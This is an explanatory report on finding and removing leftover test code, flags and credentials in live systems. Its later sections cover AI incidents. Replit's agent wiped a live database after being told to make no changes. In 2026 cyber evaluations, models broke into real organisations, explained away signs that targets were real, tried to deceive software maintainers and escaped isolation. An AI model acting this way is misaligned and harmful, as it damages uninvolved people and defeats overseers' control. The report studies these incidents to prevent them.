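Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error". A security researcher suggested that someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards, but the company denied this (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). If Anthropic is right, the safeguards operated but did not catch the file. An early version of Claude Code exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a manual step "that should have been better automated", according to ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’*.

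People disagreed about the damage. No customer data or passwords leaked, and anyone could already read the compressed code, though with difficulty. But the readable version included comments and the original names, and it revealed several unreleased features behind flags. Turning a flag off stops customers from using a feature, but anyone who reads the code can still find that feature. Anthropic sent copyright takedown notices, but TechRadar's *'The irony is rich'* reported that the code kept spreading across thousands of web pages.

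### Retired instructions and development permissions in AI products

Two episodes from July 2025 involved similar leftovers in AI products. The publicly known details of both come mainly from people with a stake in the matter.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X on 8 July. Four days later, xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the bot, not the language model itself. It said deprecated code had made Grok susceptible for 16 hours to influence from the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The company traced the behaviour to specific instructions, including one telling Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". It then removed the deprecated code.

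xAI's statement did not explain why the old code had come back into use. A few days before the episode, xAI had also added a line to Grok's published system prompt that encouraged politically incorrect claims, which may have contributed. But if xAI's account is accurate, retired instructions in plain English can do the same kind of harm as retired code. Searching for unused functions won't find these instructions, and neither will testing the model on its own.

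The other episode involved Replit, a company that offers a coding agent. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes. He reported that it still ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

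An agent needs permission to change and delete tables while an application is being built. Here the agent kept that permission after the data became live. Lemkin had banned changes only in the conversation, so the agent could still run the forbidden command. Without permission to delete live data, it could not have done this damage even if it had ignored the ban.

### How to remove what should not be there

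The owner of a system needs an inventory of its flags, debug switches, test accounts, keys, simulated services and old prompts. Microsoft advises organisations to list and classify every tenant. Its guidance on the intrusion also recommends looking most closely at privileges held by identities that are unknown or no longer used. An inventory made from memory will be incomplete, because people forget what they added and some tools add files automatically. Someone should also list the contents of each release and account for every file.

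**Give each item an owner and an expiry date.** The chain of shops from earlier might keep a list like this:

| Item | Owner | Remove by | Proof that it has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag for the new discount rules | Pricing manager | Two months after launch | No code in the release reads the flag |
| "Manager" login with the password 1234 | Head of testing | Day before launch | The live system rejects it |
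| Pretend card network | Payments manager | Day before launch | A small real payment reaches the bank |
| Debug output with card numbers | Payments manager | Day before launch | A purchase leaves no card number in the log |

The owner should be a job as well as a person, so that the duty passes on when someone leaves. Hodgson describes teams that put expiry dates on flags. For some of these teams, a test fails or the program won't start if a flag is still there after its expiry date. A failing test is the better choice for a shop because it delays the next release instead of leaving customers waiting at a till that won't start. Nobody should reuse the name of an old flag, even after its code has gone.

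**Programmers can leave test code out of the release.** Most software goes through a build, which turns the programmers' files into the package that runs. They can mark test-only code so that the build tool omits it. Varma recommends this method, called conditional compilation, for code that a firm no longer needs. A flag would only turn the code off, leaving it in the live system.

Deleting code makes it hard to turn back on quickly, which is an advantage for a finished experiment or a login shortcut. But some flags exist so that staff can switch a feature on or off quickly, such as one that lets a shop suspend online payments during a fraud attack. These flags should stay, with regular tests in both positions.

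InfoQ describes two ways to keep a source map out of an npm package. Programmers can list the files to exclude, or list the only files allowed in. The second is safer because it also keeps out new kinds of debugging files that nobody thought to exclude. Programmers can also do a trial run that shows the package's contents before they publish it.

**Test credentials should be revoked as well as deleted**, because an account still accepts a password after a programmer removes it from the code. Closing the account may not be enough either. Microsoft notes that attackers can keep their access through applications even after they lose the account they first broke into, so the owner has to withdraw each application's permissions separately. An old account should be suspended for a few weeks before it is deleted, in case a live process depends on it. Any account that could expose e-mail or payments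 should lose that access at once.

Keys inside devices are harder to revoke. Replacing a test Platform Key requires an update on every machine. Matrosov and Pagani point out that an update may not help with some other keys, because the manufacturer has permanently fixed a fingerprint of the key in the hardware. It is therefore best to check for test keys before the device leaves the factory, with a program that stops the build if it finds one.

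A program can check every server by comparing the hash of its installed copy, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, with the hash of the approved release. If the files differ, the hashes won't match. The list of servers must come from somewhere other than the installation tool, because a tool that missed Knight's eighth server might have left it out of the report too. The launch should have waited until the hashes on all eight servers matched the approved release's.

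Stored values need the same check, since two servers with identical code can have different flag settings. Before the launch, staff should write down how to undo it, including which flag to switch off first. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in such an incident and no control that compared orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.

### Whether removal makes the tests worthless

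Some engineers object to removing test code at the end, since the released program is then not the one that passed the tests. The objection is serious because other parts of the program may depend on the removed code. If the file with the pretend card network also contains the code that prints receipts, deleting the file stops the receipts. Removing code can also change timing. Writing debug messages slows a program slightly, so without them two tasks may finish in a different order and expose a fault that never appeared in testing. Knight's counter is a real example of a change that disabled a function without anyone noticing.

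After the removal, the team should build the stripped version, run the full set of tests again on it, and release that exact file, with a matching hash to prove it is the one they tested. The testing tools then have to be outside the program. For example, a script can operate the till as a cashier would, with an ordinary login. The testers should also try the things they removed. The old password should fail, the old flag should do nothing, and adding "debug" to the web address should no longer skip the password check.

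The stripped version gives less information when something goes wrong. If it fails a test, programmers can use a version with debug output to find the cause, but they then have to fix the fault, rebuild the stripped version and repeat the tests, which can add days to a release. Teams can save some of this time by building the stripped version from the start of the project and testing it every night, so that the final removal is not a large, sudden change.

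Varma argues that firms must test any code that remains in a system, even if nobody uses it. Flags multiply this work, because a program with n independent on/off flags has 2ⁿ possible combinations. Ten flags give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million, so nobody tests them all. Removing one flag halves the number of combinations.

Sometimes a team finds retired code, a debug switch or a test credential hours before a launch and has no time for a full retest. If it is code that nothing can activate, leaving it until the next release is probably safer than removing it in a hurry. If a stored value or an outside request could activate it, as with Power Peg, the team should delay the launch.

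## Finding test-only settings already in a live system

Removing test settings before a launch is easier than finding them years later, when the people who added them may have left and nobody has a list of them. To find leftover test settings, someone can inspect the settings and code, or compare what goes into the system with what comes out. Inspection can find a setting before it does harm, as it could have found Knight's Power Peg at any time in nine years. Comparing inputs with outputs finds only settings that already have an effect, but it works even when nobody knows what to look for.

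### Comparing stored settings

The owner exports the values in use on every live server and in the test environment, and lines them up. The values should come from the running programs, since a flag service or database may override what is in a file. For the chain of shops, the result might look like this:

| Setting | Test environment | Live server 1 | Live server 2 | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
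| Card network | Pretend | Real | Pretend | Server 2 approves payments and collects no money |
| New discount rules | On | Off | Off | As intended |
| Sales tax | 20% | 20% | 20% | As intended |
| Accepts "manager" with 1234 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The test login works in the live system |

Live servers that do the same job should have almost identical settings, apart from their names and addresses. Between the live and test environments, some settings must match, such as the tax rate, and others must differ, such as the card network and every password. The owner has to sort the settings into these groups before comparing them. Otherwise the comparison lists many harmless differences and leaves out the test login, which is suspicious because it is the same in both environments.

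Comparing live servers only with each other would also miss that login. Some tools learn what is normal from the settings of many machines, but *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) points out that data centres usually copy the same settings to every machine. A mistake copied to every server would look normal to these tools.

The comparison has to run often, because settings can change much faster than code. Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* reports that thousands of employees change settings, with several sets of changes per second at peak times, and that a change can expose a bug within seconds. A monthly comparison would be enough for the shops but too infrequent for Meta.

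### Checking settings before the system needs them

Some settings have no effect until something unusual happens. In one case, the settings for Squid, a program that relays web traffic, pointed to a helper program that didn't exist. Squid needed the helper only when it started a new log file, so it ran normally for days before hanging for more than seven hours. Diagnosing the problem took 48 hours.

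Xu and colleagues call these latent configuration errors. At a large American storage company, they accounted for 48% of customers' configuration problems but 75% of the most severe ones. In six widely used systems, between 14% and 93% of the settings for reliability and recovery had no dedicated check when the program started. Xu and colleagues built PCheck, which finds the code that will later use a setting and runs it in isolation at start-up. It detected more than 75% of 58 real errors.

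PCheck catches settings that fail when the program uses them, but many test settings work without errors. For example, the pretend card network would respond to the start-up check and approve the payment.

Valid settings can cause serious failures too. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five data storage and processing systems. Configuration changes helped trigger 23% of the failures. Only 30% of those changes, or about 7% of the whole sample, were mistakes. Most of the rest turned on valid features that people may rarely use. The true share of mistakes is probably higher, because the study sampled bug reports and users more often raise misconfigurations in discussion forums. *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration* (Hu, Huang and Huang, 2020)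 describes valid settings that make live systems unexpectedly slow.

Programmers can catch valid settings with bad effects by running their existing tests with the live system's values. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, adapted thousands of tests from five cloud systems this way and report that the tests detected real changes that had caused failures. At the shops, a test that expects a refund to need a manager's approval would fail with the live settings if somebody had left the approval check off.

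### Searching code and releases

A search should cover the code, its version history and the finished release, since each can contain things the others lack. The searcher looks for words such as "test", "debug", "TODO" and "do not ship", for made-up addresses, and for strings that look like passwords or keys. The searcher should then try logging in to the live system with each credential found, because an old password is an emergency only if the system still accepts it.

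Yuan and colleagues describe a failure that a search for "TODO" could have prevented. Programmers had left that note in place of the code to clean up after a rare restart. When the restart happened, a user had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to stop the leftover programs.

They then built a checker, Aspirator, that looks for such notes and for code that ignores errors. In nine widely used systems it found 121 bugs and 379 bad practices. Another 115 warnings, or 19% of the total, were false alarms. At least 27 of the bugs and bad practices involved a "TODO" or a similar note. Developers had confirmed or fixed 143 of the 171 cases reported to them, but one developer replied, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception".

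A word search probably would not have found Citigroup's filter, because the filter could have been a comparison with 089 and 100 that didn't mention tests. Programmers can find such filters by listing every place where the code discards a record and asking what each rule is for. This takes much longer than a word search, so it makes sense to start with code that feeds accounts, payments or reports to regulators.

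Flags are also hard to identify when they share a file with ordinary constants, according to *TS-Detector* (2025), which presents a tool that recognises patterns of flag use in six programming languages. GitLab, a software development platform, avoids this problem by giving each flag its own file.

### Finding and removing stale flags

A flag is stale when its feature no longer needs a switch. DoorDash, an American delivery company, classifies a flag as stale if nobody has changed it for 90 days, the code still refers to it, its owner hasn't retired it, and it isn't on a list of exceptions. Emergency switches belong on that list because they should stay in place.

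*Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports that DoorDash had more than 56,000 feature flags by May 2026, of which 1,659 were stale. The company was adding about 2,300 flags a month, and its engineers estimate that removing one by hand takes an hour or two.

Ninety days would be too short for some projects. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) traced the flags in GitLab and in Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. Both projects intend their flags to be temporary.

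| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 (74%) | 3,038 (88%) |
| Time until half the flags had gone | 734 days | 185 days |
| Longest life of a removed flag | 2,305 days | 1,696 days |
| Active flags older than that | 8 | 25 |

Tërnava's method may overstate the share of flags removed from Kubernetes. When programmers rewrote or reordered the list of flags, the method counted each affected flag as removed and added again. This happened to about 211 flags in three large clean-ups, and leaving them out would lower the share removed to about 60%.

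The difference in lifespan comes largely from how often the projects release new versions. Tërnava calculates that flags in both projects last about six releases. An owner can therefore sort flags by age and start with any that have lasted more releases than is usual for the project. The eight oldest flags in Kubernetes include one for a feature that has stayed in its earliest trial stage for more than six years.

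Older tools remove flags by applying fixed rules to the code. Uber's Piranha produced clean-up changes for 1,381 stale flags this way, but Chandratre and Datar say such rules don't suit DoorDash, where a flag's name, the code that reads it and the code that depends on it are in different files. DoorDash uses AI agents instead. One agent looks up the flag's live value and finds the affected files, an engineer confirms the value, and another agent changes the code and runs the tests.

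The live value matters because the default in the code may be out of date. For example, the code for the shops' discount rules might default to "off", even though the flag service has overridden that with "on" for a year. A tool that reads only the code would delete discounts that customers are using.

Agents tried to remove 50 stale flags at DoorDash. Engineers accepted 31 of the changes as they were and 14 after minor revision. Each attempt cost $4.79 and took 13.8 minutes on average, so attempting all 1,659 stale flags would cost about $8,000, plus the engineers' time for review. Chandratre and Datar saw no bugs from the changes. In the five failures, the agents removed most of the retired code but missed one or two links in a long chain, and an engineer had to finish the removal. DoorDash's own engineers ran the trial, which covered only that company's code in one programming language.

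### Using language models to check configurations

Results are less consistent when language models repair faulty settings. In *LLMSecConfig* (2025), one model repaired 94.3% of 1,000 Kubernetes configurations and another only 40.2%, though both models are now old. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) tested nine newer models on 231 network faults. They rarely fixed everything and often broke something else. The best models nearly always did better when given the whole network's settings than when given only the faulty files.

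These scores are weak evidence about test-only settings. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) counts a repair as successful if the file has a valid format and no longer triggers the checking tools. A file that points to the pretend card network could pass both checks. *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026) reports inconsistent detection in the Kubernetes objects that hold general settings and credentials, partly because the danger depends on how the organisation uses them. A model could usefully list suspicious settings from the whole configuration, but the people who run the system should decide which to remove.

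### Reconciling what went in with what came out

Reconciliation starts from the candidates, the records that might belong in a result. Every candidate must either appear in the result or have a recorded reason for its exclusion:

candidates = reported + excluded as duplicate + excluded as test + excluded for any other reason.

If the two sides differ, some records are missing without a stated reason or there are extra records with no known source. The candidate count must come from the unfiltered records, because a count taken after filtering will match the result no matter how many records the filter drops.

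Even a perfect balance can hide a faulty filter. Suppose a broker like Citigroup answers a request that covers four branches:

| Branch | Candidates | Reported | Excluded as duplicate | Excluded as test | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 041 | 610 | 607 | 3 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 072 | 580 | 578 | 2 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 095 (test branch) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 10B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Total | 1,204 | 1,185 | 5 | 14 | 1.6% |

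The filter has recorded 10B's real trades as tests, and the error is visible only in the row for 10B. The total still balances (1,185 + 5 + 14 = 1,204) because it includes those trades, and the exclusion rate of 1.6% looks harmless.

The ten missing trades are close to Citigroup's real average of 9.8 per affected submission across all regulators. According to the SEC, before April 2013 the firm mainly checked its submissions when the rules changed or a regulator asked about a particular one. Checking a single submission was unlikely to reveal the gap, but counting trades by branch would have shown that none of 10B's were ever reported.

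Based on the table, a simple alarm would go off if any branch on the list of real branches had trades excluded as tests. This is better than an alarm that goes off when 100% of a branch's trades are excluded, which would miss a filter that drops only some of them. The 100% alarm could also go off if a quiet branch's only trade was a duplicate.

The breakdown has to use the same field as the filter. If a shop has twenty cashiers and the filter drops Testa's sales, the shop's exclusion rate may be only 5%, but a breakdown by cashier shows 100% for her. The owner should also match individual records now and then, because one missing sale and one duplicate leave the total unchanged.

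### Limiting the ratio of output to input

Reconciliation often happens at the end of the day, which would have been too late for Knight. Its faulty program made about 19,000 trades for each of 212 customer orders. A limit on trades per order could have stopped the program within seconds.

If Knight had allowed at most 100 trades per order, the faulty program could have made no more than 212 × 100 = 21,200 trades, about half a percent of the actual number. It averaged about 1,500 trades a second over 45 minutes, so it would have reached that limit in about 14 seconds.

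Share orders can also have an exact limit, because the shares bought for a customer should never exceed the number ordered. Setting this limit doesn't require guessing what is normal. But the count has to be kept outside the program being limited, or a change to that program could disable it, as happened to Power Peg's counter.

The limit must also stop the program automatically. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but according to the SEC, nothing stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. The firm's monitoring screen didn't display the limits, gave no automatic warning and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the market opening but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. The firm ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

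The same idea works for prices. Honeycomb's *Spooky Tales of Testing In Production*, a summary of engineers' talks, describes an online marketplace where a glitch cut the price of sellers' products, including televisions and cameras, to one cent. Requiring someone to approve any price less than half the previous day's would have prevented this, though it would also have delayed a few genuine discounts.

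Ratio limits are poor at detecting small losses. In the table of branches, the ratio of reported trades to candidates is 0.984, which no sensible limit would flag. A limit that is too strict can also stop legitimate business on a busy day, so the owner should set it well above the highest recorded ratio.

### Sending a marked record through the live system

Another way to look for leftover test settings is to send a made-up record through the live system and check that it arrives everywhere it should. For example, a program could buy a cheap item from the shops' website with a real card every hour, then check the warehouse list, the bank and the sales report ten minutes later. If the order is on the warehouse list but no money has reached the bank, the pretend card network may still be active.

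The test record should match a real one except for its marker. If Citigroup had sent an invented trade from a test branch through its reporting program, the filter would have correctly dropped it, and the firm would have learned nothing about 10B. An invented trade with the code 10B and a separate test marker would have gone missing, alerting the firm to the fault. Since a fault may affect only one branch or product, the test should use each branch and product in turn.

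The test record then needs a filter to keep its false sales out of the accounts, since one purchase an hour adds 8,760 of them a year. If the filter removes them early, they never reach the later programs and the test can't check those programs. The filter should therefore be the last step before the accounts, although every earlier program then has to handle invented records.

Several precautions keep this filter from becoming the next fault:

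- It matches exact numbers. The program that creates a test purchase adds its order number to a list, and the filter removes only the orders on that list, so a real order can't match by accident.
- It counts what it removes. If the program sent 24 purchases yesterday, the filter should have removed those 24. With 25, it may have removed a real sale. With 23, a false sale may have reached the accounts, or a purchase may have got lost on the way.
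- It moves the orders to a separate file instead of deleting them, so staff can restore a real one.
- It stops working on a fixed date unless its owner renews it.

When the filter expires, any remaining test purchases appear in the accounts, where somebody should notice them. This is safer than letting the filter keep removing real sales unnoticed. In a missile-warning system, an expired filter should instead block all test messages, because a test message that reaches the public does more harm than a delay. The tests should then stop until somebody renews the filter.

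### Releasing changes to a comparison group

In a gradual release, a few servers or shops get a change first while a similar group keeps the old version. Staff compare the two groups over the same period, because sales differ between a Saturday and a Monday regardless of the software. If the results are similar, more shops get the change. Staff can use the same method to test whether an old setting still matters, by switching it off in a few shops and comparing them with similar shops that keep it on.

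Small groups can easily mislead. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 payments normally fail and a leftover setting raises this to 4. After 1,000 payments in each group, the difference could easily be chance. A common rule of thumb for the number of payments needed in each group is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the average failure rate and d is the difference to detect. With p = 0.003 and d = 0.002, n is about 12,000. This gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance.

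Staff also have to wait until the changed system has handled some live traffic. Knight installed its new code in stages, but finished before the exchange's program opened, so the stages could not have shown how the servers handled the program's orders. Honeycomb reports a similar problem at Google, where an automated data update brought down the advertising servers. The servers passed a check after receiving the data but crashed once they had answered many requests. The update went out in stages, but engineers had no way to stop or reverse it, and they spent about an hour logging in to servers to repair them.

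Gradual release can't find a fault that both groups already have. It may also miss one that affects very few people, such as a filter that drops one cashier's sales.

### Whether to test in the live system

Sending marked records and comparing groups both mean testing on the system that serves real customers. Those in favour argue that no copy of that system is accurate enough. Rickard, in *Why Do Configuration Changes Cause Outages?*, writes that "all staging environments are wrong, but some are useful". His example is a Facebook outage caused by faulty internet routing settings, which are hard to imitate in a test. The crashes at Google also depended on the number of requests, and a copy with little traffic might never receive that many.

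Yuan and colleagues found that 38% of the failures they studied occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time, so a short test would miss them. But 98% of the failures could occur on three machines or fewer, and an automated test of a single part of the program could reproduce 77%. This suggests that a small test environment can reproduce most failures. However, a failure is much easier to reproduce when its cause is already known, and the systems' own tests had missed all of these.

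So it makes sense to run every test that a separate environment can support, and to use the live system for what remains, such as real networks, outside companies and heavy traffic. Those tests need hooks, the pieces of code or special permissions that let a tester into the live system. A hook is itself a test-only setting and is reasonably safe only under certain conditions:

- Only authorised staff can use it. The login page with the "debug" input failed this condition.
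- It can create a marked record or choose a version of the code, but it can't skip a password, payment or approval check.
- A separate program limits the number and value of test records, and the person on duty can stop the test at once.
- It appears in the inventory with an owner and an expiry date.

Some tests are too dangerous even under these conditions. For example, a broker can send an invented trade through its reporting program and remove it before the report goes out. But it should not send an invented order to the stock exchange, because another investor may accept it and the broker will then own the shares.

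## Keeping a test environment away from live systems

A broker can test with invented orders and leave out the step that sends them to the stock exchange. But only the barrier around the test environment keeps an AI agent away from other people's computers. In 2026, AI models in tests by Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government got past that barrier, or ran without one, and acted against companies and people who had nothing to do with the tests.

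These were all cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems. In a common type, the capture-the-flag exercise, the evaluator hides information (the flag) on a simulated network, and the model has to break in and find it. Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards for such tests to learn what the model could do without them.

### Access that nobody knew about

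Irregular, a security company, builds simulated networks on which AI developers test their models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in Irregular's environments. Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to it. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the connection.

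The models broke into the live systems of three organisations and took data or login details. One model also published harmful software that ran on 15 outside machines.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces one incident to a company name that its engineers made up for an exercise. They checked that nobody was using the name but missed a little-known web domain that matched it. Most models stayed on the simulated network, but a few mistook the real site for part of the exercise, sometimes after failing to find the flag where it was supposed to be. Several of Irregular's customers had the same problem with this environment. According to Irregular, such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run.

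Anthropic started looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found the three incidents by the next day. They involved 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, and four of those runs had attacked the same company. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The total later rose to seven runs in four incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found runs with internet access that its first search had missed. One of them, from January, contained a fourth break-in, which Anthropic (2026) disclosed in September.

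### Access granted on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and have the same opportunities as a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. One maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

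The number of affected runs for Mythos 5 in this table follows from AISI's other figures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The nine runs are not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, which made further bad runs more likely. AISI had also made mistakes in some of the prompts, which led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

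OpenAI's case had a third cause. Its models broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems.

Each cause needs a different remedy. A connection test would have revealed the open path in Irregular's environments, but it would not have helped AISI, which already knew that its agents were online. If a model breaks through the isolation, an earlier connection test would have passed, so the evaluator has to rely on a second barrier or on someone watching the run.

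### Whether the models were at fault

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure means the model itself behaves in ways its developers don't want. Anthropic argued that the models had been told to attack and falsely assured that nothing around them was real. Simulated networks often include realistic details, so a realistic target would not have proved the assurance wrong. Anthropic also found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

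The same report contains evidence against this reading. In all four runs in which it attacked the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of the four on the grounds that the target was real.

Anthropic revised its view in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now faults the models for tending to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and for being willing to risk harm to finish the task.

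Some of the evidence comes from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from its run without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, while the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real during the run.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the transcripts with small changes, to see which ones affected the model's behaviour. For Opus 4.7 it measured how often the model still interacted with the real company's site:

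| Change to the transcript | Share of replays in which Opus 4.7 interacted with the site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The model's behavior evidently depended more on permission than on whether the target was real. With the notice in place, nearly all the remaining interactions were read-only. Mythos 5 was harder to deter. Stronger hints that it was on the real internet made it more likely to mention possible harm but did not significantly change its actions. It gave up its plan only when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of replays.

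In July, Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

Much still supports the operational explanation. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been offline. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times before the run ended.

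Irregular argues that its incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site lacked common protections and most leading models could easily have broken into it. This is a reasonable point about the models' skill, but it doesn't explain why a model would attack a site it had already described as real.

The harm in Irregular's environments probably would not have happened without the configuration error, but the error does not excuse the models. Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions at AISI, where nobody had left the internet connected by mistake. Anthropic has since concluded that it was wrong to omit from Mythos 5's training some exercises that teach a model to accept a legitimate obstacle.

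### How many transcripts somebody has to read

Anthropic and Irregular could both have read more transcripts, as Anthropic acknowledges. But reading a random sample is a poor way to find something this rare. If k of N transcripts are bad and a reviewer reads n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad transcript is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ.

With N = 141,006 and k = 6, a sample of 1,000 contains at least one of the six about 4% of the time. The chance of finding all three incidents, shown in the last column of the table, is much lower because two of them occurred in only one run each.

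| Transcripts read | Chance of at least one bad run | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | Less than 0.001% |
| 5,000 | 19% | 0.02% |
| 15,400 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 55,400 | 95% | 13% |
| 70,503 (half) | 98% | 23% |

At ten minutes each, 15,400 transcripts would take one person more than a year of full-time work. Ten minutes is optimistic, because the runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found the real company at about action 1,816 of 2,074, so a reviewer who read only the first four-fifths of the transcript would not have reached the attack.

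Reading transcripts at random works better when bad runs are common. Ten transcripts chosen at random from AISI's 122 would have included at least one of the ten bad ones about 59% of the time. An evaluator who doesn't know how common the problem is should therefore start with a small sample, but finding no bad runs in it is only weak evidence that there are none.

For rare problems, it makes more sense to search every transcript for a specific sign. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. This left 9.2 million, or about 2%, which were too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious, though Claude may have missed something.

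The search also has to cover the right transcripts. Reading all of the original 141,006 would not have turned up the January run, because it was not among them. Anthropic had relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed some of the runs with internet access. Network logs would probably be a better starting point if they cover every machine, because they record unexpected connections too.

The office of US Rep. Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. It saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism seems fair, since Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the January incident, which Anthropic disclosed after the letter, had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

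### Checks before a run

The most useful check is a program that tries to reach the internet from every machine the model might control, by contacting an outside server that the evaluator owns. These machines include the targets, because the internal research model got online through them. Someone should also run the program once with the connection deliberately open to confirm that it detects the connection, since a broken check would report every environment as sealed. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, so the check needs to happen automatically before each run.

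**Names need rechecking too.** Irregular checked its fictional company's name when it built the exercise, but people register new domains all the time, so it now plans to check continuously. Evaluators can avoid the problem by using web addresses that end in ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet, though a model might then guess that it is in a test. An evaluator who needs a realistic name can buy the domain and keep it for as long as the exercise is in use. The same check should cover invented people, products and software packages.

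**The prompt should list which systems the model may access.** Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, but not where they could look for the flag. Irregular's instructions gave the target's addresses on the simulated network but didn't limit the model to them. A better instruction would be: "Only these four machines are part of the exercise. If you reach anything else, stop and report it."

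Anthropic's later experiments suggest that it was optimistic in July, when it thought such an instruction would probably have kept Claude off the internet. When it inserted a reminder of the scope just before Mythos 5 took a harmful action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. This fell to 55% with one more turn between the reminder and the action, and to 40% with three. The scaffold could repeat the reminder at every turn with little overhead, but Anthropic did not report testing this.

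Anthropic also built simulated exercises that could not be solved within their stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are likely higher than in ordinary tests, because another AI program was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, telling a model to stay within scope does not replace closing the connection.

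**Someone should confirm that the task is possible and that the model can give up.** In the internal research model's run, the target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours, and it did so while the model was still working. The model then looked for the target elsewhere. When Anthropic replayed the run with instructions for ending a broken task without a penalty, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding the target gone. A way to give up is easy to provide, and testers can check that it works by using it themselves before the run.

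**The evaluator and the contractor should agree on the setup in writing.** Anthropic and Irregular each knew part of the arrangement, and their misunderstanding left the machines online. Irregular now plans to document every exercise's setup, assumptions and parameters with its customers. The agreement can also form part of the configuration record for the run. For one exercise it might include:

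| Question | Agreed answer |
|---|---|
| What can the model reach outside the test network? | Nothing |
| Who checks this, and when? | The contractor, by an automatic test within an hour of the start |
| What does the prompt tell the model about internet access? | That it has none and must report any it finds |
| How long do the target machines stay on? | Two days longer than the longest run |
| Who watches the run and can stop it? | Named people at both companies, day and night |
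| Who contacts an outsider if something goes wrong? | The evaluator, on the same day |

The third answer has to match the first. Falsely telling a model that it has no internet access may be worse than saying nothing, because it gives the model a reason to treat every real system as simulated. Anthropic accepts that Claude might have behaved differently if it had been told the truth about its access.

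### Watching the run

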